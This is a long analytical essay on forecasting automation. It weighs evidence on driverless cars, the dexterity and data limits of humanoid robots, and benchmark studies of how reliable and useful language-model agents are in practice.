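On the pessimistic reading, the first row is right and the wait isn't over. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's four million miles a week are about one mile in 14,000. Most companies that tried have failed, and the most successful one can't yet take its customers on a freeway.

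On the optimistic reading, engineers solved a problem that many people had written off. Members of the public can order a driverless car, and it will probably be safer than one with a human driver. Only one company has to succeed for the technology to exist, even if the failures of Uber and Cruise matter to their investors. Much of the 33 years before 2020 also went into inventing methods and waiting for faster computers. The neural networks that Waymo credits with a huge boost date from about 2012, so the cars of 1987 lacked much more than reliability.

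Today's language-model agents are more like the Google car of 2012 than the Munich car of 1987, because they already do paid work under supervision in ordinary offices. Eight years is therefore a more reasonable starting estimate for a forecaster than 33, and it should be shorter for work where mistakes do little harm and nobody has to build a vehicle. But the eight-year figure comes from a single company, chosen because it succeeded.

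## Whether robots that learn from data can become dependable workers

Engineers have found it much harder to make dependable robots that handle objects, such as those that fold towels or feed cloth to a sewing machine, than dependable driverless cars, which only have to avoid touching things. These robots matter to the forecasts because a large part of the economy is physical work, which software can't do without a machine to control. They also bear on premise 2 of the engineering argument, that the causes of delay are general. Robot makers now train one large model on as much data as possible, the method that worked so well for language. If it works as well for robots, the past decades of robotics may be a poor guide to the years ahead.

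### Fast legs, slow hands

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Robots also beat the human records for 400 and 1,500 metres. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) contrasts these races with figures from Counterpoint, a market research firm, on what buyers do with humanoid robots. Makers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

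| Use | Share of humanoids shipped |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Producing training data, and research | 27% |
| Service and guidance | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

About 3,900 robots went to factories and warehouses. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, says his company has worked with car factories since 2024, but its robots there do only simple assembly. They are less efficient than people and need retraining for each new task. Although Wang has a commercial reason to be more optimistic, he expects robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years at the earliest, and possibly not for a decade.

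In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities feel effortless to us but depend on a lot of inherited machinery. He thought abstract reasoning was more recent and that there was less of it to reproduce.

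Robots now run better than they fold. Engineers' ability to simulate running explains this better than evolution does, because legs are older than hands. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) says that simulated practice works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Whether a gripper holds a glass depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with the microscopic surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop it. But a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off without harm, as Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report from Epoch AI.

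Soft materials add another difficulty, because they change shape when a robot grips them. Lou Lingtong manages Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing robots. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), he compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, which deforms if you press too hard and slips if you don't press hard enough. Robots also can't undo many mistakes, such as overcooking an egg.

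Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

A robot on two legs can also fall on someone. Today's humanoids are stiff, and they keep their balance with powerful motors that put a lot of energy into the legs very quickly. If the robot falls anyway, a leg can swing with that energy into whoever is nearby. Brooks warns that small humanoids give a false impression of safety. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2³ = 8 times the mass, and its motors need at least eight times the energy to balance it. It also falls from twice the height, so the fall itself releases about 16 times as much energy. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A factory can put a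 fence around such a machine, but a family that wants help with the laundry can't. (Wheels avoid much of the problem.)

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks's main argument is about hands, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Makers of humanoids promise machines that can take over existing manual jobs without anyone redesigning the work. For that, the robots need hands about as skilled as ours.
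2. Companies such as Figure and Tesla plan to get this skill by training neural networks on video of people using their hands.
3. Learning from large amounts of data has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in each case, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the learning. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands. Image networks have a built-in structure that lets them recognise a cat in any corner of the picture. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
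4. Engineers could do this because people had already built technologies to store speech, pictures and writing and send them to others. Nobody has built anything similar for touch.
5. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of one sensitive type, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.
6. So video leaves out information that a robot needs, and more video won't supply it.

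For step 5, Brooks also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles repeatedly, drops a match she can't pick up, and takes four times as long.

Brooks also objects to how companies train these robots. The robot usually learns a rule that maps its current sensor readings to its current action, but he thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

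His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they aren't humanoids, so he is not a neutral observer. But his argument should be judged on its steps, and steps 3 and 5 look the weakest.

The rule that step 3 draws from three cases is weaker than it looks. Many image models since 2020 have dropped most of the built-in structure that Brooks describes and learn it from data instead. Language also fits the rule poorly. Brooks himself says that researchers had long expected a machine to need experience of the world to master language, but models then did so from text alone. One of his readers asks whether the same might happen with touch.

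On step 5, the woman in the film had relied on her fingertips all her life and had lost the feeling in them only minutes earlier. A robot that never had a sense of touch might learn to use other cues, such as the way cloth creases when gripped. Another reader mentions a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answers that there are many factory jobs she couldn't do, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out the right object.

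The best evidence against Brooks comes from Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks cites in his support. In 2025 Holson proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of household tasks, including turning a key and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. He listed the lack of touch and force sensing among the main limits of current robots. Within months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence were doing several of his tasks with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He had assumed that inserting a key would need force sensing, but it took only more demonstrations.

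These were still demonstrations. Rivière and Denain report that the success rate averaged about 52% across Physical Intelligence's Olympic tasks, and the company didn't show its robot opening any other locks. So cameras can be enough for such a task, but nobody has shown that they are enough to do it dependably. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure has put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips and cameras in their palms. If those robots become dexterous, Brooks will have been wrong about Figure, but he may still be right that dexterity requires touch.

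### How Goldberg gets to 100,000 years

Goldberg thinks robots lack data of every kind, not only touch. He starts from the text and images that developers use to train large vision-language models, and says a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view it all. The text alone gives a number of about that size. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

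11 × 10¹² words ÷ 250 words per minute ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 84,000 years

A robot needs to learn from video paired with the commands that moved its motors, and the internet has almost none. One way to make such data is teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers a robot through a task while a computer records how every joint moves. In 2025, the largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which a fleet of robots had taken nearly a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as a chatbot is trained on would take 100,000 years.

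Goldberg doesn't mean this as a forecast, and he expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually. The calculation assumes that collection never gets faster and that robots need as much data as chatbots do. If the rate of collection instead doubled every year, 100,000 years of data would take about 16 years to collect.

Collection has already become much faster. *RDT2*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a robot model that learned from over 10,000 hours of demonstrations, or more than a year of data. People recorded the demonstrations with a handheld device, without needing a robot. The robotics company Figure also records people, and claims that its collection of human behaviour, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of data every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service.

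| Who collects the data | Years of data per calendar year | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet behind the largest dataset in 2025 (Goldberg) | About 1 | 100,000 years |
| Parcel robots from the company Ambi (Goldberg) | 5.5 | 18,000 years |
| People recorded for Index (Figure's claim) | 2,100 | 48 years |

Hours of data in different rows aren't equally useful. Ambi's data comes from real robots but shows only parcels. Index covers a much wider range of activities, but it records human hands, which differ from robot hands, and it contains no motor commands. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of ordinary video, but Goldberg doubts that anyone will soon be able to recover precise finger movements from it.

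His own proposal is to have robots do paid work while they collect data. Engineers would begin with a job in which the objects vary but the task and the setting hardly do, such as sorting parcels. They would make the robot dependable by combining learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that people can test and repair one at a time. The data the robots gather at work would improve them and help with a related task, and the process would repeat from there. He says Waymo has done this with driving.

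Goldberg's other example is Ambi, which he co-founded. Its robots sorted over 100 million parcels in four years and recorded a combined 22 years of data, or roughly 520 parcels per robot per hour. A robot drops a parcel "a few times an hour". If that means three times, it succeeds 99.4% of the time. This is a little over two nines, which is enough for this product because someone can pick up a dropped parcel.

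It is unclear how far such a company can move beyond the task it started with. Ambi went from sorting parcels to stacking them, which Goldberg calls a very different skill, but stacking parcels is still far from making a bed. Companies that build general robot models hope to skip most of the steps in between.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually build one in three stages:

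1. They start with a model trained on images and text from the web, which can already tell a towel from a pillowcase.
2. They train it on demonstrations from many tasks and often from many kinds of robot. Given the images and the instruction at some moment, the model learns to predict the next short stretch of movement that the human operator chose.
3. They train it further on the job they want done. Holson describes people repeating an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times for this.

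In Figure's *Helix*, one network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one sends movement commands 200 times a second.

A robot trained to copy people can make a small error that leaves its arm somewhere no human operator put it. The model has no example to follow there, so it is likely to make a larger error. Developers therefore also need demonstrations of recovery from mistakes, which is one reason the variety of demonstrations matters as much as their quantity.

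Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. Generalisation here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. The company trained the π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes and then tested it in other homes, where it put away objects, moved clothes into laundry baskets and made beds.

According to Rivière and Denain, π0.5 came close to the performance of a model that Physical Intelligence had trained in the test homes. So data from about a hundred homes may be enough to cover most of the ways homes differ, at least for these chores. But π0.5 often failed on its first try, and unfamiliar surroundings can't have been the main reason if a model trained in those homes did little better. The company may have made good progress on generalisation while most of the work on reliability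 remained.

Its successor, π0.6, folded 50 items it had never encountered, in a new home. The company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. It says the later π0.7 can fold laundry with a type of robot for which the model had no laundry examples.

The makers of these models have a reasonable case for a general approach. Ten years ago, a language program built for one task usually beat a general one, but general models have since overtaken the specialists. Rivière and Denain see early signs of the same change in robotics. The Toyota Research Institute compared a general model, after some extra training, with models built for single tasks. Across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the general model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

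Progress in language models might help robots. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors that decide when to trust a robot model's proposed movements. Even the best supervisors made the robot model slightly worse at jobs it could already do, but the strongest language models helped with jobs it couldn't do alone.

People who know the field disagree widely about timing. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that train these models, called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem", Scientific American reported. That September, Brooks said that even the first profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

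### Figure's trials in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure released a model called Helix 2.5. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots did household tasks "without any new training". All the results below are Figure's own.

The robots had three jobs, and Figure gave no credit for partial success. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. For the towel job, it had to fold a towel completely and put it in a basket. To make a bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the duvet up into the top third of the bed and leave everything flat. If a person stepped in for safety, the trial counted as a failure.

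*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation. A model with the same design and task data, but without the pretraining on Index, succeeded in 9%.

Figure calls the trials "zero-shot", which usually means without any examples, but here only the homes and the objects were new to the model. According to 腾讯科技, Figure had trained it on these three jobs in other places, with other toys, towels and bedding. The trials therefore measure how well a robot can do a familiar chore in a new home, not whether it can learn a new chore.

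The 9% figure came from a model that started from random numbers and learned only from the task data, whereas most companies start from a model already trained on images and text (as Figure did with its previous version, Helix 02). So the comparison shows that recordings of people help a great deal, which counts against Goldberg's pessimism about learning from human movement, but it doesn't show that they help more than the usual starting point would have.

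Helix 02 needed data from the place where it was going to work. According to 爱范儿, its successor, Helix 2.5, had the same success rate across 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site, with half as much task data.

If each room has 14 toys and failures on different toys are independent, a robot that clears 56% of rooms succeeds with each toy about 96% of the time, because 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. A robot that clears 9% of rooms succeeds with each toy about 84% of the time. On these assumptions, the pretraining that raised the share of rooms cleared from 9% to 56% would have cut failures per toy from about 16% to 4%. That is a little more than half a nine, where one nine is a tenfold cut in failures.

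Another fourfold cut in the failure rate per toy would raise the share of rooms the robot clears from 56% to 87%. To clear 99%, it would have to fail on only one toy in 1,400, compared with one in 25 now, which would take nearly two more nines of reliability. The calculation is only illustrative, since 56% is the average for all three jobs. But it suggests that scores on whole chores could rise quickly for a while and then take much longer to reach the level a product needs.

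The robots were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in one video a robot needs more than five minutes to fold four towels, though it makes almost no mistakes. In another, a robot fails to grasp the last toy, changes its angle and tries again. Such recovery keeps errors from compounding.

Others in the industry say Figure's model doesn't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That claim seems too strong if the counts are right, because a robot that couldn't generalise would be unlikely to finish more than half of its chores in strangers' homes. But Figure chose the homes and the chores, and nobody outside the company has repeated the trials.

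### Epoch's assessment, task by task

Rivière and Denain published their assessment for Epoch in February 2026, before Figure's trials. For each of 14 tasks they looked for the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and rated how close the task was to commercial use. The judgement is independent, but much of the evidence comes from companies. Here are eight of the tasks:

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
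|---|---|---|
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99% success, according to interviews with roboticists |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | 95% over one hour, at a quarter of human speed (Figure's claim) |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans (Physical Intelligence's figures) |
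| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | Works with rigid plugs in the open, at 27 seconds each |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Separate skills, such as grilling meat |

Robots work best where the surroundings are controlled or failures can be tolerated. Warehouse operators can arrange shelves to suit a robot, and Amazon's Vulcan arm, which picks and stows goods in warehouses, calls a person when it can't handle something. Homes are harder because they change every day. Rivière and Denain consider transferring skills to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and they warn readers not to assume a robot can do this unless a company has shown it.

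They worry less about speed. Robots are usually three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day, and their slowness matters little when nobody is home. A household robot also doesn't need near-perfect reliability. They think one that did the laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. Figure's robot costs $130,000 by their account, and its 56% is for just three chores.

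The imaginary towel robot described earlier has a real counterpart. DYNA Robotics says its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. At a commercial laundry, the company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed inspection. That success rate was enough for the imaginary robot to save most of the labour, so it makes sense that the real one can find customers. But DYNA's commercial robots fold only towels and napkins.

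*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. That is much worse than the failure rates for robots from Figure (44%) and DYNA (about 1%). These numbers don't contradict one another, because the tasks are different, and a forecaster who quotes any of them needs to say which tasks it covers.

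### What two factory results mean

Chinese factories are now testing humanoids and similar machines on real production lines. Xinhua gives results for two of them, both from the companies.

Aitu says its robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success, for one type of product and one type of cloth. If a robot handled one piece every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour, it would fail 120 × 0.03 = 3.6 times an hour, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift.

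If a worker can straighten the cloth in 30 seconds, the failures take under two minutes of labour an hour, and one person could look after several robots. If each failure jams the sewing machine for five minutes, the line loses 18 minutes for every hour it runs. Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, so it must expect failures to cost little. Cutting failures tenfold, to a success rate of 99.7%, would leave about three per shift.

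The other result is from the G2, a robot made by PIABOT Robotics. The company says the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in a trial at an electronics manufacturer. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below 3/2,283, or about 0.13%, with 95% confidence, which is close to three nines (99.9% reliability).

But the bound applies only to that task, with those parts, on that line. It also assumes that the company didn't pick its best shift to report. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.13% would complete about one such shift in 20 without an error, so a company that ran 20 shifts could expect one error-free shift. And an eight-hour test can't show how the grippers will perform after six months of dust and heat.

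A robot that can do only one task may still be a useful product for a factory if its station does the same thing all year. This limit matters much more to a forecast that robots will take over manual work in general, because each new station would need its own data, trials and work to reach high reliability. Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving robots in single processes, and to begin combining several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

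### Results that would show the gap closing

Independent trials would help most. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that they are rare because testers need real robots and someone to reset the scene after each trial. It also reports that RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of robot models, and that some teams signed up but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. If outsiders chose 30 new homes and repeated Figure's 420 trials without a failure, they could put the failure rate below about 0.7%. Even a 90% success rate would be a large improvement on 56%.

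Figure also says success rises predictably as it adds human data. If failures keep falling at a steady rate while Index grows, forecasters will have a trend similar to the one they use for language models. If success levels off at 70% or 80% despite far more data, Brooks's view that the recordings lack something essential will look much stronger.

For factories, the key measure of progress is how much work it takes to teach a robot a new job. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of task data for most of its Olympic tasks, but its success rate was only about 52%. A robot that reached 99% on an unfamiliar job after a day of demonstrations would remove the obstacle Wang describes. The share of humanoids going to factories and warehouses should then soon climb well above 18%, and companies that have already run them for a year should order more.

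## Whether language-model agents are becoming reliable as fast as they become capable

Someone has to reset the room each time a household robot repeats a chore, but a language-model agent can repeat a task hundreds of times overnight. Researchers can therefore measure how often an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. They mostly use two scores:

- pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds.
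- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries succeed.

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* is *p*ᵏ. With five tries, the two scores are far apart:

| Success rate per try | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Pass@*k* is the relevant measure for someone who can recognise a good answer and throw the others away, while pass^*k* is more relevant to a company that sends every answer straight to a customer. The scores differ only if results on the same task vary from run to run. For example, an agent that always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest gets 90% on both.

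### Fifteen models released over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that take several steps, such as browsing the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service in which the agent must change bookings and issue refunds according to the company's rules. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

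They scored each model on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The formula for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 0.04 if the agent succeeds in three runs out of five, 0.36 for four out of five, and 1 for five or none. Using only five runs slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. A task on which the agent has a 50% chance of success should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average because five runs can't split evenly.

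To test robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, simulated faults in about a fifth of the agent's tool calls, and changed formats, such as writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was. They also had another language model check the records of each run for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

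Some parts of reliability clearly improved, including calibration. When a well-calibrated agent claims 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

But good calibration isn't enough for a user to know which jobs to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every job and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for sorting good work from bad. Rabanser and colleagues measured this sorting ability separately. It generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it hardly improved, and in some of the latest models it got worse.

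The study used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and it ran each model in only one set of agent software per benchmark. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 or anything later.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Agents may have become more useful even though their reliability scores stayed flat. Suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90%. Its outcome consistency stays at 0.64, because failing nine times in ten is as consistent as succeeding nine times in ten. But the chance that it gets a task right five times in a row rises from 0.001% to 59%. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but a customer benefits from accuracy and consistency together.

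They also discuss the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for perfect models but say it means little in practice, since current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

But the objection has some force even when agents are far from perfect. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. That minimum is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Processing a company's invoices doesn't get harder when researchers write a harder benchmark, and on a job that stays the same, rising capability will eventually make outcomes consistent.

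It won't force the remaining failures to be harmless, so a company still has to judge safety separately.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests the newest models on 544 questions that people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

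Each model answered every question six times, and its score on a question was the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, would all be right. This standard is strict. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. The main score multiplied the results for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

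The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the 16-answer test. The table shows some of the 18 models.

| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
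| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra fails differently from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the small model in the last row. Astra misses roughly 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time and answers the others correctly nearly every time, whereas Flash-Lite often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Because Astra's failures are concentrated in so few questions, it gets all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its failures were independent, that figure would be only about 70% (0.978¹⁶).

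Kelly and colleagues emphasise the gap between the 16-answer score and the chance of at least one right answer in 16, which is close to 100% for almost every model. That comparison exaggerates inconsistency, because a model can pass the easier test by solving one of the four questions and never the other three. The middle columns of the table give a fairer comparison, where the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding all four times is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.4 points for GPT-6.2 Astra.

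On these questions, consistency is keeping up with capability. Anthropic released both Fable models in the table after late July, so less than four months separate them. In that time, wrong answers on a single try more than halved, from 14.3% to 6.6%, as did the gap between the middle columns, from 9.2 points to 3.8. This looks much better than the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found, but answering one question consistently is easier than consistently completing a twenty-step web search, and these models are newer.

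Misjudged positions, miscounted objects and other errors of visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer does little to reduce them. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its 16-answer score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual questions. This should worry companies whose agents have to read charts or click the right button on a screen.

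The scores don't show how often models fail at everyday questions, because they cover only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Individual volunteers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' rate on a single try. Nobody gave people the 16-answer test, so we don't know whether they would pass it more often than the models.

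### How companies use agents they can't fully trust

Many companies put agents to work before the agents were dependable. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or being piloted (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). The teams named reliability as their main difficulty and dealt with it mostly by restricting the agent.

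In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting the agent make its own plan. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each task but can't change the order.

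Short runs help because errors have less time to compound. At 95% success per step, an agent completes 77% of five-step runs but only 36% of 20-step runs. If a person checks the work every five steps, a mistake spoils at most five steps of work, but a 20-step run then requires four checks.

Teams also limit the damage a mistake can do. An agent that investigates faults in a company's computer systems may write a report for an engineer without changing anything itself. Other agents work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and their changes reach the real system only after passing automatic checks. Just over half of the surveyed agents serve their company's employees, who can spot errors before customers see them.

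These arrangements still save time. Teams said that agents that took minutes to finish a task were about ten times faster than the people who did it before. But a supplier's new model can break a product built on the old one, so some teams keep both models running.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through professional networks and studied only systems that had reached at least a pilot, so their sample leaves out projects that failed early. Their figures also describe 2025, and teams that stopped an agent after ten steps then may allow it far more now. Repeating the survey would be one of the better ways to measure whether agents have become more dependable, because these teams have money at stake.

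### Does AI save programmers time?

Programming is the work that agents do best, so it is a good place to look for the gap between test scores and usefulness. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

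METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't firmly establish that AI saved time.

METR considers this weak evidence and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others refused to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

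Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. The average saving is 34%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

So the 19% slowdown is good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but not about today's. It is still a useful warning for forecasters, because models of that time slowed their users down even though they could already solve 40% to 50% of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems.

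### Code that passes its tests

One possible reason for the slowdown is that code can pass every automatic test and still need work. METR checked this directly in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by asking four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who had written what. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging means accepting it.)

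The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so some disagreement between reviewers is normal. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score would be 50%.

Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged the work than when the automatic tests did. Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

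Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, and METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap showed some sign of widening over time, but not when METR counted only the models that had been the best at their release.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers found this in only one of the 27 problems they checked for it. In METR's sample, the tests erred much more often by accepting code the maintainers would have rejected.

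### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis as well as software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 real freelance projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An agent does the whole project, and people compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

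Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate on freelance jobs rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 set the July record. The next-best models were Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

In nine months, the share of projects at which agents succeeded rose more than sixfold, from 2.5% to 16.1%, but the share at which they failed fell by only 14%, from 97.5% to 83.9%. The same results can therefore support optimism or scepticism. Because many abilities follow an S-shaped curve, it makes more sense to track the odds, meaning the number of successes per failure. The odds rose about 7.5-fold. If they kept rising at that pace, agents would succeed at 59% of the projects in April 2027 and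 at 91% in January 2028.

Two results are weak evidence of a trend, and part of the increase came from better software around the models. The projects are also tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

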